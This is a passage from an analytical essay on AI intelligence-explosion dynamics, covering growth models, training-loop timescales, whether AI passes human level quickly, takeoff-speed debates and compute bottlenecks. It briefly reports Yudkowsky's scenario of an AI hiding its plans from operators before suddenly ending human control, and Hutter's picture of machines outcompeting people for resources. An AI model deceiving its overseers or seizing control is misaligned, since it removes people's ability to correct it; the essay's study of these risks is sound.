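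Growth can reach infinity in a finite time even if its rate rises only slightly faster than in direct proportion to ability. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec found that dx/dt = x^1.01 does so, while dx/dt = x(1 + log x) never does, although its solution eventually overtakes every exponential. In smooth models, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time is a rare exception. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes a minimum time, this kind of growth occurs whenever the improvements grow faster than in proportion to ability.

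Singular growth also need not be fast. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four trips, yet it never reaches infinity. In the second, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. A has risen by about 2 after four trips, but it reaches infinity after roughly a hundred times the length of the first trip. For anyone wondering whether people would be left behind, the first process is much more alarming, even though it has no singularity.

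*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a less artificial case. It adds a delay to the standard model, so that an improvement adds to the AI workforce only some time after its discovery. Any fixed delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r. The paper then sets r at about 1.39, a figure from the supplement to Chan and colleagues' warning. Without a delay, and with efficiency at first doubling about every four and a half months, the model reaches infinity in under 17 months. With a three-month delay it never does, but in the long run the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain about half a year later, and a trillionfold gain about half a year after that. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast.

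This is far faster than 16-fold a year, although the delay is three months in both cases. Each generation only doubles ability in the reworked Solomonoff example, whereas in Li and colleagues' model the proportional gain keeps rising, because a larger workforce achieves more in the same three months. Which example is more realistic depends on how much a growing workforce can usefully do in parallel, and Trammell's ceiling on parallel work is a reason to doubt that the proportional gain would keep rising for long. Ord considers a constant proportional gain quite plausible, but the theorem doesn't require it.

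### Growth of 10, 20 and 30 per cent

Suppose that some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. On the simplest equations, a growth rate that rises with ability means that a singularity is coming. But if the rate simply went on rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and 81 million times after two, and still finite at every date. (In Ord's smooth version it grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months.)

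Monthly growth rates of 10, 15 and 30 per cent would instead fit the formula 30/(4 − t), where t is the month, which goes to infinity in the fourth month. Measurements of AI ability are far too rough to tell 15 per cent from 20 reliably, so three months of data could not show which path AI was on.

Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, and high returns later can make up for low returns now, so Ord treats a measured return above or below the threshold as limited evidence. He suggests also looking at whether returns are changing and how far the generation time can fall, and he thinks governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times. Generation times would be easier to check than most estimates of r, because a company knows when it started a training run and when it began using the model.

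### How long the loops take

Several loops are already running, and their generation times differ widely. The times below come from Ord and from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

| What AI improves | Rough length of one trip |
|---|---|
| The scaffold: the instructions and tools around a model | seconds |
| A finished model, through further training | days or more |
| The next leading model, trained from scratch | about three months |
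| Chip designs, up to a usable stock of new chips | many months |
| The number of chip factories | years |
| A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | decades |

Even if the shortest loop could run millions of times, Ord thinks it would soon run out of improvements, because each fast loop covers only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may find some gains, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged, and the larger gains come from the slower loops.

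Training runs may also get shorter. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers the objection that three-month training runs would hold up progress. A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. A sixth doubling can be used to halve the training time, so that training keeps up with the faster pace. Progress would still accelerate, but somewhat more slowly.

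The delay is larger if automation arrives suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software initially improves about ten times as fast as in 2025, and the first training run takes 100 days. The simulated software level reaches infinity after about 16 months, compared with 5 months if new algorithms take effect at once. An explosion within ten months looks unlikely on these assumptions, unless training runs are already much shorter or quick improvements to finished models turn out to be large.

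Ord and Forethought disagree less than they appear to. Forethought argues that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating, and Ord argues that the acceleration cannot go on for ever. The simulation reaches infinity only because it lets training time shrink without limit. But Forethought itself estimates that training software has room to become only about a trillion times more efficient, or 40 doublings. If a laboratory used one in six of those doublings to speed up training, it could halve the training time six or seven times, from three months to about a day. Faster chips might cut it further, but the time would not fall to zero.

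In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) expresses the same limit using a reproduction number for AI improvements, rather like the neutron count in Fermi's reactor. It compares how strongly a gain in ability feeds back into research with how quickly further gains get harder. If it is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Adding researchers or chips makes that effect grow faster, but only up to a limit. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can at most double every six months, or quadruple in a year. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback can raise that limit.

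No one knows the shortest possible doubling time. Forethought considers it conceivable that effective computing power, meaning computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, could eventually double about once a day, roughly a hundred times as fast as in recent years. It argues that developers can test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. The flies show that some kind of computing matter can be copied very fast, but they are poor evidence about chip factories because, as Forethought points out, a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software.

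### From human speed to machine speed

If the generation time has a minimum and each trip improves ability by a constant proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and ability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
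4. Ability comes close to some ceiling and levels off.

In the three-month example, the second phase lasts less than four years. The third phase then multiplies computing speed by another million in five years, unless it reaches a ceiling first. Models of singular growth may describe the second phase well, but they fail when the third begins. An observer who saw the growth rate stop rising might conclude that the explosion was over, even though growth had just reached its fastest rate.

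The real curve would probably be less smooth, because the feedback loops start at different times. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold, slows down, and picks up again when AI and robots make better chips and more of them. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough can raise the ceiling and start a new burst of self-amplifying progress, so a plateau might last only until the next breakthrough.

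### Where growth would stop

An ordinary exponential process, such as bacteria multiplying in a dish, ends when it runs out of room or food. Ord lists several things that AI could run out of:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose a game in which the other side had too great an advantage, and it could not predict every chaotic system.
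- *Resources.* The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading to others would take a very long time.
- *Hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *Learning method.* The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing power than some other kind of system would.
- *Data.* Much useful knowledge is not written down anywhere, particularly practical skills and knowledge of particular circumstances.
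- *The starting point.* Flaws in the first self-improving systems might stall progress before any of these limits mattered.

A superintelligence might not be perfectly rational or know practically everything, though people who discuss it sometimes assume it would. An explosion could end at one of the limits on Ord's list, such as the limits of neural networks, and leave machines that were far more able than people but still made mistakes. Two explosions could also end at different levels.

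Forethought has tried to estimate how far away some of these limits are. It supposes that the first AI system to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person's brain uses in learning. Closing that gap would make training software more efficient by five factors of ten, and Forethought guesses that another seven are possible beyond the brain. Better chip technology might add six, but only about two with the current type of chip. Making more chips might add five, or fourteen if people captured all the sun's energy. These estimates are very rough, particularly the seven beyond the brain, since nobody has built a learning system that good.

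Data is the limit AI companies are closest to reaching. Their models have learned from human writing and from demonstrations by human experts, and no such supply exists above the human level. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought accepts that this would slow an explosion. AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had seen, by thinking for longer or by practising on problems with answers they can check. They would also have trouble understanding the methods they invent. Today's models understand current methods well partly because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them, which a new method would lack.

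Forethought argues that progress would still accelerate. If the lack of human data makes every step take 50 per cent longer, each step can still be shorter than the one before. This is correct if the percentage stays the same, but it might not. Computers can check a mathematical proof however advanced it is, but business strategies and research plans may become harder to judge as they get better. If so, the percentage would rise with each step, and progress in those fields could slow or stop not far above the human level.

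### Finite but far ahead

Good's claim requires a large gap, not an infinite one, so the fact that growth must stop somewhere is a weak reply to it. The people who built the early models understood this. Solomonoff wrote that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations have broken down, and that infinity was "a bit high" as a forecast. He still thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within about 11 years. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, space rockets, nuclear bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. Ord similarly warns that AI could be dangerous without explosive growth. If it only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

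A ceiling also does little to determine how quickly AI would approach it. Burtsev ran several scenarios with the same fixed ceiling, placing human-level general AI halfway up and superintelligence at 80 per cent. Getting from one to the other took 72 years without any feedback from AI to AI research, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tried. He chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so neither figure is a prediction.

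The reply would be strong if the ceiling were low. Neural networks trained on human data might level off slightly above the best human experts, and Ord's theorem doesn't rule that out. Forethought's figures can also sound larger than they are. If ability keeps rising with effective computing power as it has in recent years, all the remaining software progress would amount to about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But those jumps would start from systems that already matched the best human researchers, so four of them would probably leave humanity far behind.

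Generation time matters mostly because it affects how much warning people would get. If software really has room for 40 doublings, they would take ten years at three months each, a little over three years at one month each, and less than six weeks at one day each. The machines would end up equally capable in all three cases, but only the ten-year case would give a government time to pass a law, see how it worked and amend it.

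## The rear view mirror: whether machines would pass the human level quickly

How much warning people get also depends on how quickly machines pass the human level. In a common driving metaphor, machines catch up with humanity, draw level for a moment, then pass and soon leave it shrinking in the rear view mirror. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, instead described a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station" and would probably rush straight through.

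Anyone who uses these pictures makes four assumptions. The first is that there is a single road, so one mind is always ahead of or behind another. The second is that the human level is a short stretch of that road. The third is that people stand still while machines move, which is even clearer in Bostrom's version, since a station can't move. The fourth is that people travel separately from machines, so whatever speeds up the machines doesn't carry people along.

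### From the village idiot to Einstein

The argument that human intelligence spans only a short stretch of the scale comes mainly from Yudkowsky. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he describes a diagram from his lectures. People usually picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky's line has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and continues far to the right. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, notes that Bostrom's book follows Yudkowsky on this. Bostrom also turned the diagram into a timetable in a talk quoted by Haas (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* In that timetable, AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot, but is beyond the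 physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

Yudkowsky's main reason is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both had a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differed at most by what he calls "engine tweaks", much less than either differed from a chimpanzee's. He also argues that minds could be much smarter than Einstein's, because human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over who gets the meat. People must concentrate fully to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, which suggests that trillions of synapses could be put to better use.

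The arithmetic example is good evidence that there is room above the human level, but it isn't evidence of how far apart two humans are. That part of the case depends on the anatomy, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was not persuaded. When he saw the diagram at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, the research group AI Impacts also rejects the inference that machines would pass through the human range quickly because human brains are so similar. Two cars of the same model can match in almost every part, yet one barely moves because its fuel line is blocked. That small difference shows how easily a good design can go wrong, not how long an inventor would need to get from a car that crawls to one that runs well. Likewise, if the least able people have small faults in a shared design, their brains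 can be nearly identical to Einstein's while the gap in performance is very large.

Human performance seems to vary a lot. A forum post, *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?*, argues that on many tasks the median practitioner is closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the field. AI Impacts similarly concluded in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is substantial compared with the range of intelligence below it, but left open how far intelligence could extend above it.

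### From beginner to champion

If the range of human ability were narrow, machines should have taken a long time to reach the level of a human beginner and then very little time to reach the champion's. AI Impacts looked up how long machines took to get from beginner to champion level in several fields.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years | Ended in the 1990s |
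| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years | Late 1950s to late 2000s |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years | Before 1987 to 2017 |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years | Late 1990s to late 2010s |
| ImageNet, a test of image recognition | Untrained to trained person | 3 years | First half of the 2010s |

Chess fits the timetable worst. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first programs already played about as well as human beginners, so the stage that should have been long took no time. Crossing the human range, which should have been quick, then took half a century. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* describes about four decades of programs beating steadily better players before one passed the world champion, Garry Kasparov, then roughly another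 decade before programs were clearly superhuman.

Progress in Go looks sudden or slow depending on where one starts counting. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts that in six months, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. But AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that programs were playing at beginner level before 1987, so a professional who had followed them since then would have had about thirty years' notice.

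These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, because his diagram is about natural ability, and the difference between a beginner and a champion is mostly training. But machines have to match trained people to replace them, so the wider range is the relevant one for judging how much warning people would get.

The more serious doubt is whether old games are a guide to current AI. AI Impacts (2020) found that image recognition took only three years, although over a narrower range. AISafety.info, an introductory website, points out that investment, hardware and software efficiency have all been growing exponentially, so a year of AI research now involves much more effort than a year of chess programming in the 1970s. The most striking recent case is mathematics, where Patel described AI going from four-digit addition to a Millennium Prize problem in three years.

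Language models allow a loose test of Bostrom's timetable. If GPT-2, released in 2019, was roughly at the chimpanzee's level and GPT-4, released in 2023, had passed the village idiot, that stage took four years. Getting from there to the level of the best mathematicians took another three, and by then AI had still not matched the best people in many other fields. Three years is much longer than a few moments but much shorter than 49 years.

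The record better supports the idea that machines would pass the human level quickly once they have reached it. In chess and Go, the champions' level did not slow programs down. AISafety.info notes that they took only years to go from matching the best players to being so much stronger that human input was no longer useful.

Progress in language models may slow near the human level because data above that level is scarce, a problem chess programs never had. Bostrom thought existing hardware and written material could speed up the passage through the human level. But a participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his chapter on the subject, objected that both are one-off boosts that developers had probably already used up.

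### Measuring the distance

Chess programs progressed in a straight line on the Elo scale, but that is only one way to plot their progress. Ord explains that Elo ratings are derived from a more basic number, the player's strength. A player ten times as strong as another has ten-to-one odds of winning. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points.

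AI Impacts puts a human beginner at about 800 points and the highest human rating on record at 2,882. The difference of 2,082 points corresponds to odds of about 160,000 to one. Spread evenly over 49 years, it is a gain of 42 points a year, which makes a straight line on a graph. The same gain can be described just as correctly as a doubling of the odds every 2.8 years, which makes an exponential curve.

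Machines overtake people in the same year on both scales and take the same time to cross the human range, but that range takes up a different share of each scale. Yudkowsky's diagram can't be right or wrong until someone specifies what a centimetre on it represents. If it represents a year of AI research, the chess record counts heavily against the diagram. If it represents a difference in anatomy, the diagram may be accurate, but nobody can use it to predict how quickly machines will pass the human level.

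Even when a measure of ability grows to infinity, the underlying improvement may be small. Suppose a system gets 99 per cent of its tasks right, then 99.9 per cent, then all of them. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate rises by one percentage point. Ord compares this to the apparent singularity at the edge of a black hole, which physicists eventually recognised as a product of their coordinates. Similarly, an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, but other systems could still be much more capable.

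### Many roads

The writer Kevin Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea that evolution is a ladder with people on the top rung. Biologists now draw evolution as a disc, with every living species on the rim and equally evolved. He argues that intelligence likewise consists of many abilities, which different minds combine differently. A squirrel remembers where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that does not make it smarter than people. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and expects AI to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

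*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, makes the related logical point that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence presupposes that all the minds on it can be ranked by intelligence. If they can't, the graph may show exponential growth in something other than intelligence.

Kelly is right that intelligence isn't a single ladder, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If one system did better than another at every task anyone cared about, it would be ahead however the tasks were weighted. Good defined his machine this way, and Chalmers's version of the argument needs only correlated abilities. So the disagreement is about whether machines would gain abilities together or separately.

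Kelly expected these abilities to arrive separately. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind could never beat specialised ones at their own jobs, just as no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. Language models have developed differently. *Facing the Precipice of History*, a newsletter essay, cites results from 2026 on open problems in mathematics and physics and on work tasks from 44 occupations. This is one enthusiast's selection, but developers did not need a separate kind of system for each of those occupations. Better models have tended to improve at many things at once, as one would expect if the abilities were correlated. Kelly also asked why humans couldn't already be at the upper limit of intelligence. Programs now play chess and Go better than any human, so humans are not at the limit in those two abilities, and the same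 may well be true of mathematics.

Ord's list of remaining gaps includes continual learning (acquiring new skills on the job, as an employee does), learning from few examples, and creativity. He also shares the worry that performance may level off where answers can't be checked. *Superhuman isn't well specified* adds that a remote worker needs many soft skills that are hard to teach a machine or even to measure. If a skill can't be measured, we can't tell how close machines are to overtaking people at it.

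The gaps make it hard to give a single date for the overtaking. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans "across nearly all cognitive domains". On that definition, the date depends on the abilities that improve most slowly. But a system that was far ahead in science, hacking and persuasion could change the world years before it met the definition, even if it still couldn't learn a new job from three examples.

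### The fast-thinking dog

In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh published a set of objections to the idea of a singularity. The best known is that faster computers need not become smarter than people, just as a dog will never play chess however much its brain speeds up. Vinge had used the same example to distinguish the speed of thought from its quality. Walsh also objected that the human level is an arbitrary place to expect a take-off, since nothing in nature makes it special.

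The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) considers Walsh's objections far from conclusive. Speed doesn't help the dog because a dog can't do any part of a physicist's work. A system that can do most of that work does benefit, because speed lets it do more of what it can already do. Walsh's point still applies to whatever today's systems can't do at all. If a model can't keep what it learned last week, running it a thousand times faster may not help it remember.

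Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), adds that software has advantages besides speed. People can copy it, its code is easier to change than DNA, and copies can share complex ideas directly. Walsh warns that some problems are too hard for any computer. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence only has to be better than people at the many problems that have solutions.

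The human level is also less arbitrary than Walsh suggests. It is the point at which machines can join the research workforce in large numbers, even though nothing in physics or in intelligence itself marks it.

### Watching and taking part

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) also considered how the machines would look to the humans they leave behind. He imagined an accelerating society of software minds, which he called insiders, and ordinary biological people, whom he called outsiders.

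The insiders' activity would soon become too fast for outsiders to follow. For a while outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later they could measure only rough statistics, as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. If the insiders' minds and everything around them sped up by the same factor, life inside would feel normal to them and only the world outside would seem to slow down. Hutter asked whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither group experiences one.

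He thought outsiders would eventually be unable to recognise the process as intelligent. One of his arguments is that an efficient society compresses its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. This argument is weak because people could judge the insiders by their products. A compressed film also looks like noise, but anyone can watch it once a computer has unpacked it. People could likewise recognise new medicines and faster chips as achievements, even if nobody understood how the insiders had made them.

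Being left behind by machines is less of a threat to people than having to compete with them for land and energy. Hutter also distinguished between inward and outward explosions. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, and outsiders can watch in safety. Outsiders have to compete for resources in an outward explosion, because more and more matter becomes computers. He expected people to lose that competition, with no option except to flee and eventually nowhere to go.

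People might also keep up by joining with the machines. Hutter thought that connecting brains to computers would help only for a time, because the biological part can't grow much and the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking until the biological part was superfluous. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) questions whether people and machines are separate in the first place. It describes the explosion as happening in groups of people and AI systems working together, and in that sense "already here". If this is right, the explosion partly carries people along, at least for as long as they remain useful partners.

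People also improve. AI Impacts thinks the highest human chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without computers, because the best players learn from them. But the programs kept improving as well, and no champion has caught up, so the gap can grow even as people get better.

### Abrupt or gradual

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* that the change would probably be gradual. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. A slow takeoff therefore means that AI has a large impact sooner, before superintelligence arrives.

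Replying to Christiano in a written discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system always comes first but denied that its effect must be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of its plans from its operators would have good reason to wait, while one that could hide all of them might act at once. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until such a system suddenly ended human control.

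Yudkowsky's main example was the chimpanzee, which he thought has at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano explained this by saying that evolution never selected chimpanzees or humans for usefulness, so usefulness could jump when the two lines separated. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he thought they should make steadier progress. Yudkowsky replied that the important lesson was that evolution changed relatively few genes and got an animal that could eventually build nuclear plants, so some small change in design must bring a huge range of abilities. He thought developers might come across a similar change in AI before weaker systems had spread through the economy.

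Both men used Go as evidence in a wider dispute about trends, and AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, supports Yudkowsky's side fairly well. He noted that it contained little new technology and still broke the trend in performance. A reader of Astral Codex Ten partly reconciled the two views by suggesting that progress may have looked incremental inside Google DeepMind, which built the program, and abrupt to everyone else. If so, whether a change counts as gradual depends partly on who sees the intermediate versions.

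Since 2021 language models have mostly developed as Christiano expected. They have grown broader and more useful over several generations, and they have come to write most of the code in AI companies without being far better than people at everything. His economic test remains open because world output has not doubled in four years, and Yudkowsky expected no such doubling anyway. Closing one of the remaining gaps in the models' abilities could still cause an abrupt jump. If a developer solved continual learning, for example, models that already knew a great deal might suddenly become able to do many jobs they had been failing at because they could not keep learning.

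Christiano's slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now. A law that took four years to pass and enforce would apply to an economy twice the size of the one the government had studied. Yudkowsky doubted that early warnings would help much in any case. He pointed to Covid, when vaccine design took a day but regulators still moved slowly.

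Machines can leave people behind without improving any faster after they pass the human level. Chess programs gained an average of 42 rating points a year over those 49 years. At that steady pace, a program that drew level with the world champion would be roughly a 15-to-1 favourite 11 years later.

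## Whether scarce computing power and slow experiments hold research back

Testing an idea for a better way to train AI usually requires training a model, which takes chips and time, whereas a chess program can try out a move in its own memory with very little computing power. The first reply from complementarity is therefore that, with a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers may achieve little more than a thousand would.

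Running AI researchers takes chips too, and Chan and colleagues based their figure of 20 million researchers on OpenAI's whole capacity for running models. A company has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas, and the chips it uses for testing are its experimental compute. The share used for running AI is already growing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that AI coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

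Some models of an intelligence explosion leave this conflict out. Tadepalli found that both of his conditions for an explosion held in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he counted only the chips that run the researchers. That figure doesn't account for a shortage of computing power for experiments, though he acknowledges that research labour could depend heavily on it.

### A thousand times the researchers on the same chips

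Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. F is the research effort they produce together, and it replaces labour in Jones's equation. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company minimising its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

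Suppose that labour and compute have equal weights, and that AI multiplies the labour by 1,000 while the stock of chips stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponents are both −1, and research effort rises to

F = 1 / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/1,000) ≈ 2

The table shows how many times research effort rises for other values of σ.

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
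| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the fixed input limits output no matter how much labour is added. One well-known estimate of σ for labour and machinery in American manufacturing is 0.7. If σ were the same in AI research, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make it only about five times as productive.

Scarce chips can also change the condition for progress to keep speeding up, which in the standard model was r > 1. The condition stays the same if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, software progress can't keep accelerating on fixed chips unless β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as more are found. But then human researchers alone could already have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

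Even the middle case requires a high r. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. Labour's weight would then be one-third, so r would have to exceed 3. None of the central estimates of r comes close. Ho and Whitfill's own figure for language models is 1.89, which gives 0.63 when multiplied by labour's weight, below the required 1.

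They also estimated r with compute counted as an input. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. Those figures give an r of just under 1 even before the reduction to a third.

### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's compute per employee changed as computing power got cheaper relative to wages, and they defined K in two ways. In the raw-compute version, K is the amount of computing power available for research. In the frontier-experiments version, K is the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, so a company whose models grow tenfold needs ten times the compute to run the same number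 of experiments.

| Data | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Labour replaces compute easily in the raw-compute version but hardly at all in the frontier-experiments version. In the latter, the main estimate of σ, which measures how easily one replaces the other, is −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

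The two results differ so much because computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the full size of a model became more expensive relative to wages because models grew so fast. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power as it became cheaper, which is what they would do if they were substituting it for labor. But if they spend a growing share on something whose price is rising, as with the near-full-size experiments, they probably can't do without it.

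Whitfill and Wu's data are poor. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that one news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues was that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, nine times as much as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The assumption is a particular problem in the frontier-experiments version, where it implies that the number of experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu concede that their estimate from that version could be badly wrong. They also had only 27 data points, headcounts that included non-research staff, and salaries based partly on job advertisements.

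Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They say the data are weak and that it is unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs get larger. Chan and colleagues read the evidence as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they too don't know whether experiments must grow that way.

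The companies' budgets give a reason to doubt that raw compute and labour are strong complements. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the leading companies' staff have recently grown two- to threefold. If the two were strong complements, chips would by now be idle for lack of researchers, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips. Instead, they spend most of their money on chips. The objection is therefore strongest when it is about large experiments rather than chips in general.

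Only one raw-compute estimate of σ is below 1, at 0.89. With equal weights, that value would rule out endless acceleration on fixed chips, but research effort could still rise to more than 300 times its present level.

### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson calls limited compute the best objection to a software-driven explosion, but he doesn't find it convincing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs in the formula doubles research effort for any value of σ, so the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

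This works only if experiments can stay the same size. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1 per cent as much compute as the company's largest training run. When the algorithms improve, the company trains a more capable model on the same chips, and 1 per cent of that run takes as many chips as before, so the company can run no more useful experiments than it could before. It could avoid this by training models no more capable than the old ones and spending all its gains on research, but then it would have many more AI researchers without having cleverer ones.

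Davidson answers that the world can now run far fewer experiments of near-frontier size than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't.

Progress in algorithms has itself depended on larger training runs, which weakens his point. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small gains at low compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such innovations could account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. So part of what looks like a decade of steady discovery may be a few discoveries whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. Estimates of r based on that decade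 would then be too high for a company whose stock of chips had stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model. In it, an AI system's ability equals its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. If that limit is 100, raising the algorithms' quality from 50 to 100 doubles the system's ability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Further improvements to the algorithms would not help until the company got more chips.

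A laboratory can also run smaller experiments, since researchers already use small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones. If results at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run 1,000 times as many experiments on the same chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed multiplier like this doesn't affect whether there is an explosion. It speeds up the process by a large amount, but only once. To keep the loop accelerating, researchers would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of the largest run, and at some point they may no longer be able to learn much about a huge model from a tiny one.

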